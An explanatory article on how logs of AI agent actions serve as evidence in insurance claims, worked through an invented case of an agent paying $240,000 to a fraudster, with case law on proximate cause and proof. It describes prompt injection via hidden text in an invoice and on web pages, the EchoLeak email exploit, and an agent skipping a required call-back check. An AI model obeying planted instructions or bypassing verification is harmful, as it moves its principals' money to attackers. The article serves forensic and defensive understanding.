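# Logs of AI agent actions as evidence in insurance claims

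## AI agents, insurance claims and a disputed payment

An AI agent is a system in which an AI model plans and takes actions through software tools, with limited human supervision of each step. Agents can place orders, change software and move money. When an agent causes a loss, the company that used it may file an insurance claim. The company and its insurer must then agree on what the agent did and why, or have a court decide. Often no employee can explain the decision because the agent made it, so most of the remaining evidence is the log, the records that the agent's software writes as it runs.

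In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) argue that the central difficulty in such claims is the forensic work of establishing what happened, why, and whether the policy covers that chain of causes. Without good records, they argue, the insurer's investigator has little to go on except the policyholder's account. Their lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in this market, but this point is hard to dispute.

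### One run, from request to payment

In an invented example, a wholesaler uses an agent to pay suppliers' invoices, and an employee asks it to process whatever has come in. The request goes first to the scaffolding, the ordinary software around the model. The scaffolding assembles the model's input from the system prompt (standing instructions that the developer or deployer wrote beforehand), the employee's request, and a description of the available tools. A rule about confirming changed bank details by telephone would be in the system prompt.

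The model then produces text. Some of it may be a reasoning trace, which the model generates while working towards an answer or action. Some of it is a tool call, a structured request to outside software, here the mailbox. The model cannot open a mailbox or move money by itself, so the scaffolding runs the tool call and adds the result, an email with a PDF invoice attached, to the model's input, where it becomes retrieved context. Another tool call fetches the matching purchase order from the accounts database. If the amounts agree, the model issues a payment call with a payee, an account number and a sum.

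There is usually some check between that call and the bank. The scaffolding may filter the call, or hold any payment above a set limit until a person approves it. An override is a human decision that approves, changes, stops or bypasses what the agent would otherwise have done. According to *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break*, from the trade outlet PYMNTS, finance chiefs are moving approval outside the AI and tying each authorisation to an exact amount, recipient and account, so that the agent cannot alter the transaction afterwards. The trace is the ordered record of the whole run, from the request through the model calls, retrievals and tool calls to any human decision.

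Different parties commonly supply these parts. A provider supplies the model or the AI system, the wholesaler, as deployer, uses it in its business, and an outside firm may have written the scaffolding. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) classes the system prompt and the scaffolding as system factors, which stay the same from one use to the next, and the task, the tools and the information as contextual factors, which change with the deployment. The classification is meant to show which party could have prevented an incident. An insurer deciding whom to pursue for the money wants to know much the same thing.

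The model receives the system prompt, the employee's request and the text of a stranger's invoice as the same kind of input. Developers try to train models to give some sources priority, such as a system prompt over a document, but this is a trained tendency and can fail. Prompt injection exploits this weakness by getting the model to treat text from an untrusted source as an instruction. Ezell and colleagues cite an exploit of Microsoft 365 Copilot in which testers planted instructions in an email and extracted sensitive information without the user's knowledge. They add that scaffolding may include a scanner for malicious instructions, which may miss some.

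### From notice to payment or denial

The online guide *Loss or Claim Adjustment* divides an insurance claim into four main steps, which vary somewhat with the type of insurance: notice to the insurer that a loss has occurred, investigation, proof of loss, and payment or denial. Being late with notice or proof of loss can cost the insured money. In *What to Know About Cyber-Enabled Fraud and How Insurance Can Help*, DeField, Weeks and Moore (2026) list the timing of notice and the deadline for proof of loss among the conditions that brokers should point out to clients before a loss occurs.

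A claims adjuster runs the investigation for the insurer. According to a claims-handling article on LexBlog (2026), the adjuster reviews the notice, checks that cover exists, and then meets the insured and any witnesses where the loss happened. The adjuster explains at the outset that the policy requires the insured to prove its loss. When the loss is a payment made by an AI agent, there are no premises to inspect, and the staff may have seen nothing. If the adjuster doubts that the policy applies or suspects fraud, the insurer may demand documents and question the insured under oath under a first-party property policy. *Adjusting the Commercial Property Loss*, a chapter for practitioners, warns that an insured who refuses loses all right to payment.

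The proof of loss is the insured's formal statement of what it lost. According to *The Sworn Statement in Proof of Loss*, it is meant chiefly to give the insurer the facts it needs to settle, refuse or do something in between. Adjustment, in the narrow sense, means fixing the amount. *The Adjustment of the Commercial Property Loss* (2018), an American Bar Association handbook chapter, describes the statement of loss that the adjuster draws up at the end as a summary of the investigation in figures.

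Some regulators set deadlines for handling claims. The Texas Department of Insurance's *Consumer rights for commercial property insurance* gives the insurer 15 days to acknowledge a claim and confirm that it is investigating. Once the insurer has all the information it needs, it has 15 business days to approve the claim, deny it with reasons or ask for more time. If it approves the claim, it must pay within five days. The decision period doesn't start until the insurer has the information it needs, so a policyholder who takes two months to extract the necessary agent logs probably delays its own payment by two months.

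Insurers deny claims because no loss occurred, the policy had lapsed or excluded the loss, the loss fell outside the agreement, or the insured broke a condition. A bank statement shows whether the money left the account. The agent's actions can determine whether the loss falls within the agreement and whether the insured kept to the conditions.

### Whose loss, and does the policy mention AI?

First-party insurance covers harm to the policyholder's own money, property, systems or operations. Liability insurance covers claims that outsiders bring against the policyholder. A single misdirected payment can involve both. The wholesaler's missing money is a first-party loss, but the genuine supplier still hasn't been paid. *AI-Powered Fraud*, a guide from the law firm Taft, notes case law under which a company must still pay its vendor if the vendor knew nothing of the fraud and the company was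 best placed to avoid it. If the wholesaler then sues the firm that built its agent, that firm faces a liability claim for the same money. The claim may fall under the firm's errors-and-omissions policy, which covers mistakes in professional services.

Cover for AI losses also differs in whether the insurer meant to provide it. Cover is silent when a policy neither names nor excludes AI losses, and the broker Gallagher calls such exposures "silent AI". Cover is affirmative when the policy names and insures those losses. The terms come from an earlier problem with cyber risk. *Silent AI*, by the law firm Kennedys, recounts that the Lloyd's of London insurance market eventually required first-party property policies either to exclude cyber losses or to cover them expressly.

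A policy that neither explicitly includes nor excludes AI losses can favour the policyholder, since broad wording may cover a loss that its drafters never imagined. But an insurer that never priced the risk has a strong reason to contest the claim, and Trout and colleagues describe this silent cover as a legal battle between insurer and insured waiting to happen.

Affirmative cover changes what the parties dispute. *AI Risk Is Here*, in the trade magazine Risk & Insurance, quotes the definition of AI that Munich Re and its affiliate HSB use in their products: "any statistical model, which produces an output or takes an autonomous action". The wholesaler's agent would easily meet that definition. But one of those products covers inaccuracies of AI systems, and the parties would still have to argue, on the facts, about whether a payment to a fraudster counts as an inaccuracy.

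### The disputed payment

In this invented case, a wholesaler's accounts-payable agent read an emailed invoice with new bank details and paid $240,000 into the new account, which belonged to a fraudster. The system prompt required a call-back to the supplier, but the agent paid without one. Someone had set the approval limit at $250,000 instead of $25,000, so the payment went out without human approval. The invoice PDF contained hidden text stating that the new details were already verified. An employee had also told the agent to clear the queue quickly.

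This scenario is plausible. OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an incident-monitor entry with an AI-generated summary, reports that the security company Zscaler documented two active campaigns in which hidden instructions on malicious websites led agents to make unauthorised payments. The mechanism is the same, although those attackers used web pages instead of invoices.

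The facts allow five rival explanations:

- Model error: the model had an adequate instruction to call back and would have ignored it even on a clean invoice, so the wholesaler may look to an affirmative AI policy or to the provider.
- Misuse: the employee pushed the agent outside its authorised scope by hurrying it past a required check, which points to the employee and, if there was dishonesty, to the employee-theft part of a crime policy.
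- Configuration error: a person would have caught the payment at a $25,000 limit, so the loss belongs to whoever set the limit, either the wholesaler itself or an outside installer with an errors-and-omissions insurer.
- Prompt injection: the model treated the hidden text as an instruction, which makes the loss resemble an attack on a computer system and brings in cyber or computer-fraud cover.
- Ordinary business failure: a competent clerk with the same invoice and the same backlog would probably have paid too, so this is plain invoice fraud, for a crime policy with the right extension.

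More than one of these may be true at once, and applying insurance law then requires identifying the proximate cause, the one the law treats as effective.

How a fraud is classified can change how much an insurer pays, as in *SJ Computers, LLC v. Travelers Casualty and Surety Company of America*, decided by the US District Court for the District of Minnesota in 2022. A fraudster emailed a computer dealer fake vendor invoices with new bank details, then broke into the purchasing manager's email account and forwarded them to the chief executive. The chief executive phoned the vendor, reached only voicemail, and wired $593,555 before anyone called back. The company's crime policy paid up to $100,000 for social-engineering fraud (tricking a person) and up to $1,000,000 for computer fraud, and treated the two as mutually exclusive. SJ Computers first claimed under the lower limit, then noticed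 the higher one and tried to switch. The court held that this was social-engineering fraud and dismissed the suit. Under the same limits, the wholesaler would recover at most $100,000 of its $240,000 if its loss were classed as social-engineering fraud, but potentially all of it if the loss were classed as computer fraud.

The wholesaler's position is more unusual than that of SJ Computers, because the policy defined social-engineering fraud as the misleading of an "Employee or Authorized Person", and possibly no person at the wholesaler read the invoice. If nobody did, the loss might count as computer fraud, which has the higher limit, especially given the hidden text. But the policy also barred computer-fraud claims for losses from fraudulent instructions used as source documents, and a fake invoice looks very much like one. On that wording, the wholesaler could recover nothing under either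 category. The court in SJ Computers did not need to consider this point because the case involved a human chief executive.

Other policies have similar language. In *Star Title Partners of Palm Harbor, LLC v. Illinois Union Insurance Company* (2022), a federal appeal under Florida law, the Eleventh Circuit considered a clause that covered a loss only if an employee was misled, an employee relied on the deception, and the transfer request was verified under the insured's own procedures. Star Title lost because the fraudster had posed as a mortgage lender, which was not an employee, customer, client or vendor of the company. The court did not decide whether the verification requirement was met. That requirement could be decisive for the wholesaler, because the call-back rule in the system prompt is arguably one of its procedures and the insured must generally prove a covered loss.

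Wells (2026), in *AI‑driven fraud and corporate crime*, reports that crime insurers continue to suggest that the use of AI will not affect recovery on an otherwise covered claim. Wells still advises companies to check their policies, because these commonly define an employee as a "natural person" and cover may come into question once AI fills the role. The insurers' assurance is useful in a renewal meeting but carries less weight in litigation over the policy wording.

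The alternatives also have gaps. Standard crime cover may not pay even when a human is deceived, because some courts treat an authorised employee's instruction to the bank as genuine, according to an article in the National Law Review. Insurers sell social-engineering endorsements to fill that gap, but DeField and colleagues put the usual cap on this cover at $250,000 or less, and some policies require a separate call or email to confirm new bank details. They also describe a cyber policy with a $100,000 limit for fraudulent transfers and a $1 million retention, the part of a loss that the insured bears first, so the insured would recover nothing on a $240,000 loss. Cyber cover also often depends on terms such as "unauthorized access", but Morgan Lewis' *When a Cyber Loss Has No Conventional Hacker* (2026) points out that an agent may start with valid credentials and permission to use the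 system.

### Monitoring, debugging and evidence

The wholesaler probably has logs already, but it may have kept them to monitor the agent in operation rather than as evidence for a claim. Trout and colleagues list the signals that would interest an insurer during the life of a policy, including which tools an agent uses, how often a provider blocks its requests, and whether human checkpoints trigger as designed. Totals and samples are often enough for this kind of monitoring. They can show that large payments are going out without approval, but they may not include a usable record of the disputed payment.

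To debug the system, an engineer at the wholesaler might lower the approval limit, strip hidden text from incoming PDFs and reword the system prompt in one afternoon. If the next few hundred invoices go through properly, the engineer doesn't need to know which change fixed the problem. The insurer does, because the answer may decide which policy pays.

The wholesaler, its insurers, the provider and any installer each gain from some of the five explanations and lose from others, so each has a motive to doubt the others' records. General accounts of the system's behaviour would do little to prove to them what happened in this case. Morgan Lewis advises companies to preserve logs of the system's instructions, permissions, decisions and human approvals. Here, those logs would show the system prompt, the employee's message, the $250,000 limit, the payment call and the absence of any approval.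 Mondaq's *How Artificial Intelligence (AI) Is Reshaping Fraud Risk* recommends the original email files with their headers rather than screenshots alone.

Trout and colleagues go further and describe logs of inputs and outputs as contemporaneous evidence that is hard to contest afterwards. That seems too strong a claim for a log that only the claimant has held since the loss, on its own servers. Honest conduct can also damage the evidence. An engineer who corrects the limit to $25,000 the next morning without saving the old value has made a sensible repair, but may have erased the simplest proof of the configuration error.

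## What counts as the cause of a loss under a policy

The hidden text, the wrong approval limit, the employee's hurry and the fraudster's invoice may all have contributed to the wholesaler's loss. The insurer has to distinguish between several ideas of cause to decide whether the policy pays.

A but-for cause is an event without which the loss would not have happened. The wrong limit is a but-for cause if, under a $25,000 limit, the payment would have gone to a person who would have stopped it. The wholesaler's decision to buy the agent and the genuine supplier's habit of billing by email are also but-for causes. The proximate cause is narrower. i-law's *Law of Insurance Contracts* defines it as "the dominant or effective or operative cause" and applies that definition to both the events a policy covers and those it excludes. Causes are concurrent when two or more combine to produce one loss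 and each is effective enough to count as proximate.

Fault is separate from cause and concerns whether somebody broke a duty or was careless. Businesses buy insurance partly against their own staff's carelessness, so an adjuster may conclude that the wholesaler set the limit negligently and still pay. The cause under a policy also differs from an engineer's root cause, which is the weakness whose repair would stop the failure from recurring. Here that might be that one employee could change a payment limit without a colleague's check, and the search may lead back through years of design decisions. Courts have long refused to go back that far. Francis Bacon, whose maxim of 1596 is the origin of the term "proximate cause", wrote, "It were infinite for the law to consider the causes of causes".

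### The effective cause need not be the latest

The word "proximate" in insurance law comes from Bacon, who meant the immediate cause, but it no longer has that meaning. The best-known example is *Leyland Shipping Co Ltd v Norwich Union Fire Insurance Society Ltd* (1918). The owners had insured a ship against perils of the sea under a policy that excluded the consequences of hostilities. A German submarine torpedoed her 25 miles from Le Havre. Tugs brought her into the harbour, where a gale bumped her against the quay. The harbour authorities feared that she would sink there and block it, so they ordered her to a berth inside the outer breakwater, where she grounded at each ebb tide until her bulkheads gave way. The owners said that the sea had sunk her. The House of Lords held that the torpedo was the proximate cause because it was "proximate in efficiency", so the insurer owed nothing.

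Some of the judges in that case thought the answer was common sense. A century later, the UK Supreme Court set out the reasoning in steps in *Financial Conduct Authority v Arch Insurance (UK) Ltd and others* (2021). A court first interprets the policy and asks, on the evidence, whether a covered peril played any part in causing the loss, and whether an excluded peril did too. It then asks whether such a peril made the loss inevitable in the ordinary course of events. Human actions in between do not usually break the chain of causation unless they were wholly unreasonable or erratic. The harbour authorities' order was an ordinary response to a sinking ship, so the torpedo remained the cause.

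In the wholesaler's case, the model's payment call, the scaffolding's check against the limit and the bank's transfer all came between the hidden text and the loss. None of these steps was abnormal, and neither side would gain much by arguing that the bank transfer was the last event. It is less clear whether an agent's choice counts as an intervening act at all. Judges developed the rule for people, and a court might treat the agent's conduct as the working of a machine, more like the ship's bulkheads than the harbour authorities. This may not matter much here, since an agent that pays as the hidden text prompted it to is not acting erratically.

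The parties can also agree on a different test. The Marine Insurance Act 1906, which English courts also apply to other insurance, makes the insurer liable for losses proximately caused by an insured peril "unless the policy otherwise provides". Words such as "directly or indirectly caused by" can make a looser connection sufficient. However, the UK Supreme Court doubted that it matters much whether a policy uses "following", "arising from" or "as a result of".

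The choice of proximate cause can also decide which insurer pays. After Russia invaded Ukraine, aircraft lessors claimed for planes stranded in Russia, under policies with separate all-risks and war-risks sections. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Russian Aircraft Lessor Policy Claims* (2025) puts the insured value of the 147 aircraft and associated equipment at over $4.5 billion, and the trial took five months. According to Quadrant Chambers' *Russian Aircraft Insurance LP Claims* (2025), the judge found that the loss was proximately caused when a measure known as GR 311 came into force, which was a "restraint" or "detention" under the war-risks cover, and not by any all-risks peril. A wholesaler with a crime policy from one insurer and a cyber policy from another could face the same kind of dispute over a much smaller sum.

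### An insured cause and an excluded cause

Under English law, if a loss has two proximate causes and only one is insured, the insurer must pay as long as the policy doesn't exclude the other. The rule is harsher on the policyholder if the other cause is excluded. In *J. J. Lloyd Instruments Ltd. v. Northern Star Insurance Co. Ltd* (1986), a Court of Appeal case usually called *The Miss Jay Jay* after the yacht involved, the yacht sank through a combination of adverse seas and defective design. The policy covered the adverse seas but neither covered nor excluded the design defects that made the yacht unseaworthy. The two causes were about equally effective, so the insurer had to pay.

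The leading case on exclusions is the Court of Appeal's *Wayne Tank & Pump Co. Ltd. v. Employers' Liability Assurance Corporation Ltd* (1973). Wayne Tank had installed equipment at a plasticine mill to pump stearine, a wax, through a plastic pipe wrapped in heating tape. One of its employees switched on the current and left the installation unattended. The pipe could not withstand the heat, and fire destroyed the mill. Wayne Tank's liability policy covered the employee's negligence but excluded loss caused by the nature of goods it had supplied. Lord Justice Roskill said that when two causes operate together and the policy expressly excludes one, "the Policy does not pay". The UK Supreme Court has since described this as the general result, subject to the policy's wording.

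Under this rule, a cause can predate the loss by many years. In 2021 a controlled detonation of a newly discovered wartime bomb damaged buildings at the University of Exeter, whose policy excluded loss "occasioned by war". In Open Legal Blog Archive's *In The University of Exeter v Allianz Insurance PLC* (2023), which reproduces the opening of the judgment, Lord Justice Coulson concedes that gut feeling might resist applying those words to an explosion 79 years after the bomb fell, but the university lost. Simmons & Simmons' *War exclusions and proximate cause* explains that the court treated the dropping of the bomb and its detonation as concurrent causes of roughly equal efficacy, since neither would have caused the loss without the other. A bad setting that goes unnoticed in an agent's configuration for a year is similar to the bomb in this respect.

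### Where the but-for test breaks down

In most cases, an event counts as the cause of a loss only if the loss would not have happened without it. This is the but-for test, and the insurers in the 2021 litigation argued that it must always be met. Businesses had claimed for their losses in the Covid-19 lockdowns under clauses that typically covered the effects of disease within 25 miles of their premises. The government had responded to cases across the whole country, and it would almost certainly have imposed the same restrictions even if there had been no disease within 25 miles of a particular business. On the insurers' argument, hardly any policyholder could recover.

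The UK Supreme Court rejected the argument with examples in which the but-for test gives an absurd result. In one, two fires start independently and combine to burn down a house that either would have destroyed alone. Neither fire is a but-for cause, yet everyone would say the fires burned the house down. Philosophers and lawyers call such a result overdetermined. In another, twenty people push a bus over a cliff when thirteen or fourteen would have been enough. No one person's push was necessary or sufficient, but it would be odd to conclude that nobody caused the bus to fall. The court held that each case of illness was an equally effective cause of the government's measures, so one case inside the circle was enough. The same difficulty could arise if an agent reads forty documents before it acts and a dozen of them influence it towards the same action.

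Courts had already allowed recovery without but-for causation in disputes about legal costs. The UK Supreme Court cited an Australian case in which 39 claimants sued a firm of solicitors. Thirty-six won, and the firm's policy excluded their claims because of fraud. The firm could still recover the cost of defending the other three claims, even for work that also served the excluded ones. By the same reasoning, if the wholesaler sued the outside installer of its agent on several grounds and the installer's policy covered only one, the installer might recover the cost of having the agent's logs examined.

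The judges thought the main weakness of the but-for test was that it counts too many things as causes, but they kept it and agreed that it gives the right answer in the vast majority of insurance cases. An insurer under an affirmative AI policy could therefore still argue that a competent clerk would have paid the same invoice, so using an agent made no difference. That argument needs evidence of what a clerk would have done with the same invoice, while a dispute about prompt injection needs evidence of what the same agent would have done with an invoice without the injected instructions.

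### Actual causation

In *Causes and Explanations* (2005), the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a precise definition of actual causation, meaning what caused a particular event, as opposed to what tends to cause events of that kind. An analyst represents the episode as variables joined by equations. In the two-fires example, A and B each equal 1 if the corresponding fire starts, and H equals 1 if the house burns. The equation is H = A or B. Both fires started and the house burned, so all three variables equal 1.

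The but-for test sets A to 0 and leaves B alone. The house still burns (H stays at 1), so A fails the test. Halpern and Pearl also let the analyst change other variables, to see whether A would matter in some related situation. If the analyst sets B to 0, the house burns when A is 1 and survives when A is 0. A is therefore an actual cause, and by symmetry so is B. Broadly, the definition also requires that, with A at its real value, the house still burns whether the analyst makes all of the other changes or only some of them, and that the supposed cause contains no unnecessary parts. Halpern revised the definition in 2015 so that the analyst may hold other variables only at the values they really had. Under that version, the two fires together are a cause, and each fire alone is only part of one.

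The 2005 definition gives the same results as the UK Supreme Court for the fires and the bus. Unlike insurance law, it has no equivalent of efficiency and does not cover exclusions, which come from a contract. Every but-for cause is also an actual cause under the definition, so the decision to build a ship can count as a cause of its sinking if the analyst includes that decision in the model. An expert who testifies that the wrong limit was an actual cause of the payment has therefore answered only the first question in the legal inquiry, which is whether the event was causally involved at all.

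The definition is more useful as a warning that changing one thing at a time can miss causes. Suppose that the hidden text and the employee's message about clearing the queue would each, on its own, have led the agent to skip the call-back. An engineer reruns the agent once without the hidden text and once without the message, and sees the same payment both times. These runs would wrongly suggest that neither was a cause, just as the but-for test does with the two fires. Only a run with both removed would reveal the mistake. Such runs can also produce numerical estimates of a step's effect, but English courts may have little use for those estimates in choosing between concurrent causes. According to the UK Supreme Court's press summary of *The Financial Conduct Authority v Arch Insurance (UK) Ltd and others* (2021), the court rejected as unworkable the insurers' proposal to weigh COVID-19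 cases inside the circle against those outside it.

### American rules

American courts also look for the efficient cause. In *Lanasa Fruit Co. v. Insurance Co.* (1938), a cargo of bananas rotted after the ship ran aground and arrived late. The fruit was sound when loaded and would have been fit for sale if the ship had arrived on time. The US Supreme Court held that the stranding, which the policy covered, was the proximate cause, although the decay came later.

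That was a marine case, and state law governs most other policies. In many states the efficient proximate cause decides the whole claim. The insurer pays if the policy covers that cause, even if an excluded cause also contributed, and pays nothing if the policy excludes it. In *Sabella v. Wisler* (1963), a leading example from the Supreme Court of California, a house stood on badly compacted fill, a sewer pipe leaked, and the ground subsided. The policy excluded settling, but the insurer had to pay because the court attributed the damage to the builder's negligence with the pipe, which had set the other causes in motion. In *Garvey v. State Farm* (1989) the same court preferred the term "predominant cause". A policyholder who would lose under *Wayne Tank* can therefore win under the American rule if the court finds that a covered cause was predominant.

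Insurers responded with anti-concurrent-causation clauses. A typical clause excludes any loss that a listed peril causes directly or indirectly, regardless of what other causes contribute or in what order. In *Leonard v. Nationwide Mutual Insurance Company* (2007), a federal appeals court applied one to a Mississippi house that Hurricane Katrina had damaged. The policy covered wind damage and excluded flood damage. The court enforced the clause, so the policy still covered damage done by wind alone but not damage done by wind and water together. But the Supreme Court of Washington held in *Safeco v. Hirschmann* (1989) that an insurer cannot use such wording to avoid paying when a covered peril is the efficient proximate cause, and California's courts have ruled similarly.

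### The rules applied to the $240,000

Now suppose the hidden text and the wrong limit were both necessary for the loss. The agent would have called the supplier if the invoice had been clean, and a person would have stopped the payment if the limit had been $25,000. Suppose also that the policy covers losses from hostile instructions planted in a computer system, and that its financial limit and retention allow payment of the full $240,000.

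If the policy has no term about settings, the fraud is insured and the limit is neither insured nor excluded. Under the English rule in *The Miss Jay Jay*, the insurer must then pay in full. The wholesaler's carelessness about the limit is irrelevant unless another term makes it relevant. The wholesaler would probably also recover in an American state that looks for a single efficient cause, since the fraudster's text started the payment process. The risk of losing is slightly higher there, because a court that considered the limit the predominant cause could hold that the policy never covered the effective cause. If a policy covered neither cause, the insurer would pay nothing, even without an exclusion.

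Now suppose the policy excludes loss caused by configuration errors. Under *Wayne Tank*, the wholesaler recovers nothing if the wrong limit and the fraudster's hidden text are both proximate causes. It would have to argue that the text was the only proximate cause and that the limit was merely a missing safeguard, since some safeguard could have prevented any theft. This argument has some force, because a but-for cause need not be proximate. But the decision in the Exeter case depended on two events that were each insufficient alone to cause the loss, and the limit and the text closely fit that description. The insurer probably has the stronger argument in England. An American court applying the efficient-cause rule would choose one cause. The wholesaler would receive $240,000 if the court chose the text and nothing if it chose the limit.

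The insurer's position is strongest if an anti-concurrent-causation clause accompanies the exclusion. It then needs to show only that the configuration error contributed to the loss, which it did on the assumed facts. The wholesaler would recover nothing in a state that follows *Leonard*, even if everyone agreed that the fraud was the predominant cause. In Washington, it could still recover everything by showing that the fraud was predominant. An English court would start from the wording and would probably enforce a clear clause, since the Act lets the parties choose their own test. The same reasoning applies if an AI exclusion instead removes losses from prompt injection and the policy covers the faulty setting.

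### Who has to prove it

Generally, the insured must prove a loss within the cover, and the insurer must prove that an exclusion applies. Each must do so on the balance of probabilities, which American courts call the preponderance of the evidence. Legal 500 reports that in the Russian aircraft case, the court accepted that the test for whether the lessors had lost their aircraft permanently could be "more probable than not".

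A party can fail to meet that standard even when its explanation is the only one left. In *Rhesa Shipping v Edmunds* (1985), known as *The Popi M*, a ship had sunk in calm seas and fair weather. Her owners blamed a collision with a submerged submarine, and the insurers blamed wear and tear. The trial judge thought the submarine very unlikely but accepted it because he had ruled out the alternative. The House of Lords reversed his decision. It held that a judge need not choose between two poor explanations and may instead find that the party with the burden of proof has not met it.

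A missing record can therefore hurt either side. If nobody kept the original PDF, the wholesaler may be able to show that its agent paid the wrong account but not that a hostile instruction was the reason, and its claim then fails under a policy that covers only hostile instructions. If the PDF survives but the engineer overwrote the old limit, the insurer may be unable to prove the configuration error its exclusion depends on, and may have to pay for an excluded loss. Under an all-risks policy, the wholesaler usually has to prove only an accidental loss of the insured kind, so gaps in the record mostly hurt the insurer. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers encourage or require structured forensic reports as a condition of settling major claims. If insurers made the policyholder supply the report, much of the practical work of proof would shift back to the policyholder.

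The policy's wording also determines how precisely the policyholder must prove the cause. Suppose the surviving logs rule out everything except prompt injection and model error, which are equally likely. A policyholder covered only for prompt injection loses, because they have not shown that it was more likely than not the cause, while one covered for both does not need to prove which one it was.

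## The records an investigator needs

To distinguish between the five explanations of the wholesaler's payment, an investigator has to reconstruct what the model received, what it produced, and what the surrounding software and staff did next. Much of this information exists only while the agent is running, so someone has to decide beforehand to save it. Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Predictable Paths*, warn that text an attacker has inserted into the model's input may not persist after the incident.

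### What the model received

The employee's exact message shows what they asked the agent to do. "Clear the queue quickly" is a request for speed, while "don't bother with the call-backs" is an instruction to break a rule. After a $240,000 loss, the employee and the employer may remember the message differently, and without the text neither can prove or rule out misuse.

The system prompt shows what the agent should have done. An error counts as model error only if the agent's instructions were adequate, so the wholesaler has to produce the prompt that was in force at the time of the payment, including its call-back rule. The current prompt is not enough, because developers revise prompts and a small revision can change an agent's behaviour. Ezell and colleagues cite a May 2025 incident in which a change to the system prompt of Grok, xAI's chatbot, led it to raise a political topic in unrelated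 conversations.

The deployer also has to save the retrieved context as the model received it, which may differ from the document on file. A person who opens the fraudster's PDF sees an ordinary invoice. If the scaffolding extracts the PDF's text, the model also receives the hidden line about verified bank details. If the scaffolding strips hidden text or truncates long documents, the model may never receive that line, in which case the injection can't explain what the model did. The original PDF is evidence of an attempt, but the investigator needs the assembled input to show that the attempt reached the model.

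An agent's memory is information it stores in one run and reads in another. If the fraudster had sent an email three weeks earlier, and the agent had saved a note that the supplier's new account was verified, the disputed run would contain a clean invoice and an unexplained payment. An investigator who had only that run's records would probably blame the model. Pustozerova and colleagues recommend recording everything the agent reads from memory and every change it makes to it, and keeping a full copy of any memory the agent can alter.

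### What the agent, its controls and the staff did

The model's outputs include its tool requests, its messages to the user and any reasoning trace. An investigator can use them to tell whether an error came from the model or the scaffolding. If the model's tool request named the supplier's old account and a bug substituted the new one, the fault lies with the firm that wrote the scaffolding, not the model's provider. A reasoning trace may also show whether the call-back rule played any part, although such traces do not always reflect how the model reached its answer.

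For each tool call, the investigator needs the arguments (for the payment, the payee, account number and sum) and the result. The bank's records would show the transfer, but not which request produced it. The investigator also needs records of failed calls. Suppose the agent tried to place the call-back, the telephone tool returned an error, and the agent paid anyway. Paying was still a mistake, but the agent did not simply ignore the rule, and whoever maintained the telephone connection becomes part of the dispute.

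If the wholesaler had a filter for malicious instructions, it may have missed the hidden text, or an engineer may have switched it off the week before. The investigator can tell which only if the scaffolding saves the filter's verdict, version and threshold for every document, including the ones it let through. Ezell and colleagues lacked this kind of information when they analysed EchoLeak, the Microsoft 365 Copilot exploit. Copilot's scaffolding did not catch the malicious email, but they could not fully determine where the defences fell short because its design is not public.

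A useful record of a human approval or override identifies the person, the time, the exact transaction and what the approval screen displayed. A manager who saw "supplier payment, $240,000" made a different decision from one who saw the old and new account numbers side by side. A useful record also includes the time between display and click, since an approval after two seconds suggests that nobody read the invoice. A log of raw mouse events is a poor substitute because, as Pustozerova and colleagues point out, a click on a region of a web page is hard to interpret unless the software also records that the region was the approve button.

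The approval record may determine which limit applies under a policy like the one in the SJ Computers case, because it shows whether a person read the false invoice. Without that record, both sides would depend on testimony about who read which email.

Some overrides leave nothing in the agent's log. An administrator may suspend the approval rule for an afternoon, or an employee may release a held payment on the bank's website, and the deployer has to collect records of those events from other systems. The scaffolding should also record checks that end without human involvement, with the amount, the limit and the result. Otherwise a missing approval could mean that the rules required none or that somebody lost the record. Pustozerova and colleagues distinguish the autonomy a design allows from the autonomy the agent exercised at the time of the incident. The wholesaler meant its agent to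 act alone up to $25,000, but the agent acted alone up to $250,000.

Each tool call also runs under an account, either the employee's own or a separate one for the agent. The investigator needs to know which account was used and what it had permission to do at the time. Both facts matter when deciding whether there was misuse and whether policy terms such as "unauthorized access" apply. If five people and an agent share one login for the payment system, the wholesaler may be unable to prove that the agent made the payment.

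### Versions, settings and the outside world

A provider can change a model without changing the product's name. Ezell and colleagues describe OpenAI's update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025, which left the model excessively flattering. OpenAI later suggested that several changes that had looked beneficial individually may have combined to produce the effect. An investigator who doesn't know which version of the model and scaffolding ran cannot connect a loss to such an update or be sure that a later replay tests the same system.

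Settings include the approval limit, the list of tools the agent may use, and the model's temperature, which controls how much its output varies from run to run. The investigator needs to know both the value in force and who entered it. If the record shows a limit of $250,000 but not who entered it, the wholesaler can prove that there was a configuration error but not who made it.

The last item is the state of outside systems. Ezell and colleagues ask developers to retain details of a tool's state before, during and after the agent used it. For the wholesaler, the important detail is the supplier's entry in the accounts database. If the entry still held the old bank details, the mismatch was a warning that a careful clerk would have noticed. If someone in the office had already entered the new ones, the agent paid the account on file, which makes the insurer's argument that a clerk would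 have done the same much stronger. Many databases overwrite old values, so a search a month later may not show what the agent found.

### Matching records to causes

Ezell and colleagues set out most of these items in a table that links each piece of information to the kinds of cause it helps to identify: system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors. Cognitive errors are failures to notice an input, understand it, choose a suitable action or carry the action out. They apply the term to observable behaviour, without assuming that agents think as humans do. A condensed version of their table follows.

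| Information | System factors | Contextual factors | Cognitive errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Activity logs* | | | |
| System prompts | Yes | | |
| User prompts and external information | | Yes | |
| Logs of scaffolding components | Yes | | |
| Reasoning traces, model responses and actions, log metadata | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| *System documentation and access* | | | |
| Documentation, change logs and system artifacts | Yes | | |
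| Configuration (such as version, random seed and temperature) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Access to the model and system | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| *Tool information* | | | |
| Tool version, permitted actions, instructions, access requirements, stored data, state and errors | | Yes | |

Records of configuration and access mainly help reconstruct an incident. An investigator can sensibly start with the model's responses and actions because they are relevant to every kind of cause, but they rarely show which one was responsible. A request to pay $240,000 into the wrong account looks the same whether the model read a hidden instruction or overlooked a visible rule. To tell the two apart, the investigator needs the external information and the system prompt, which are the texts deployers are least likely to have kept.

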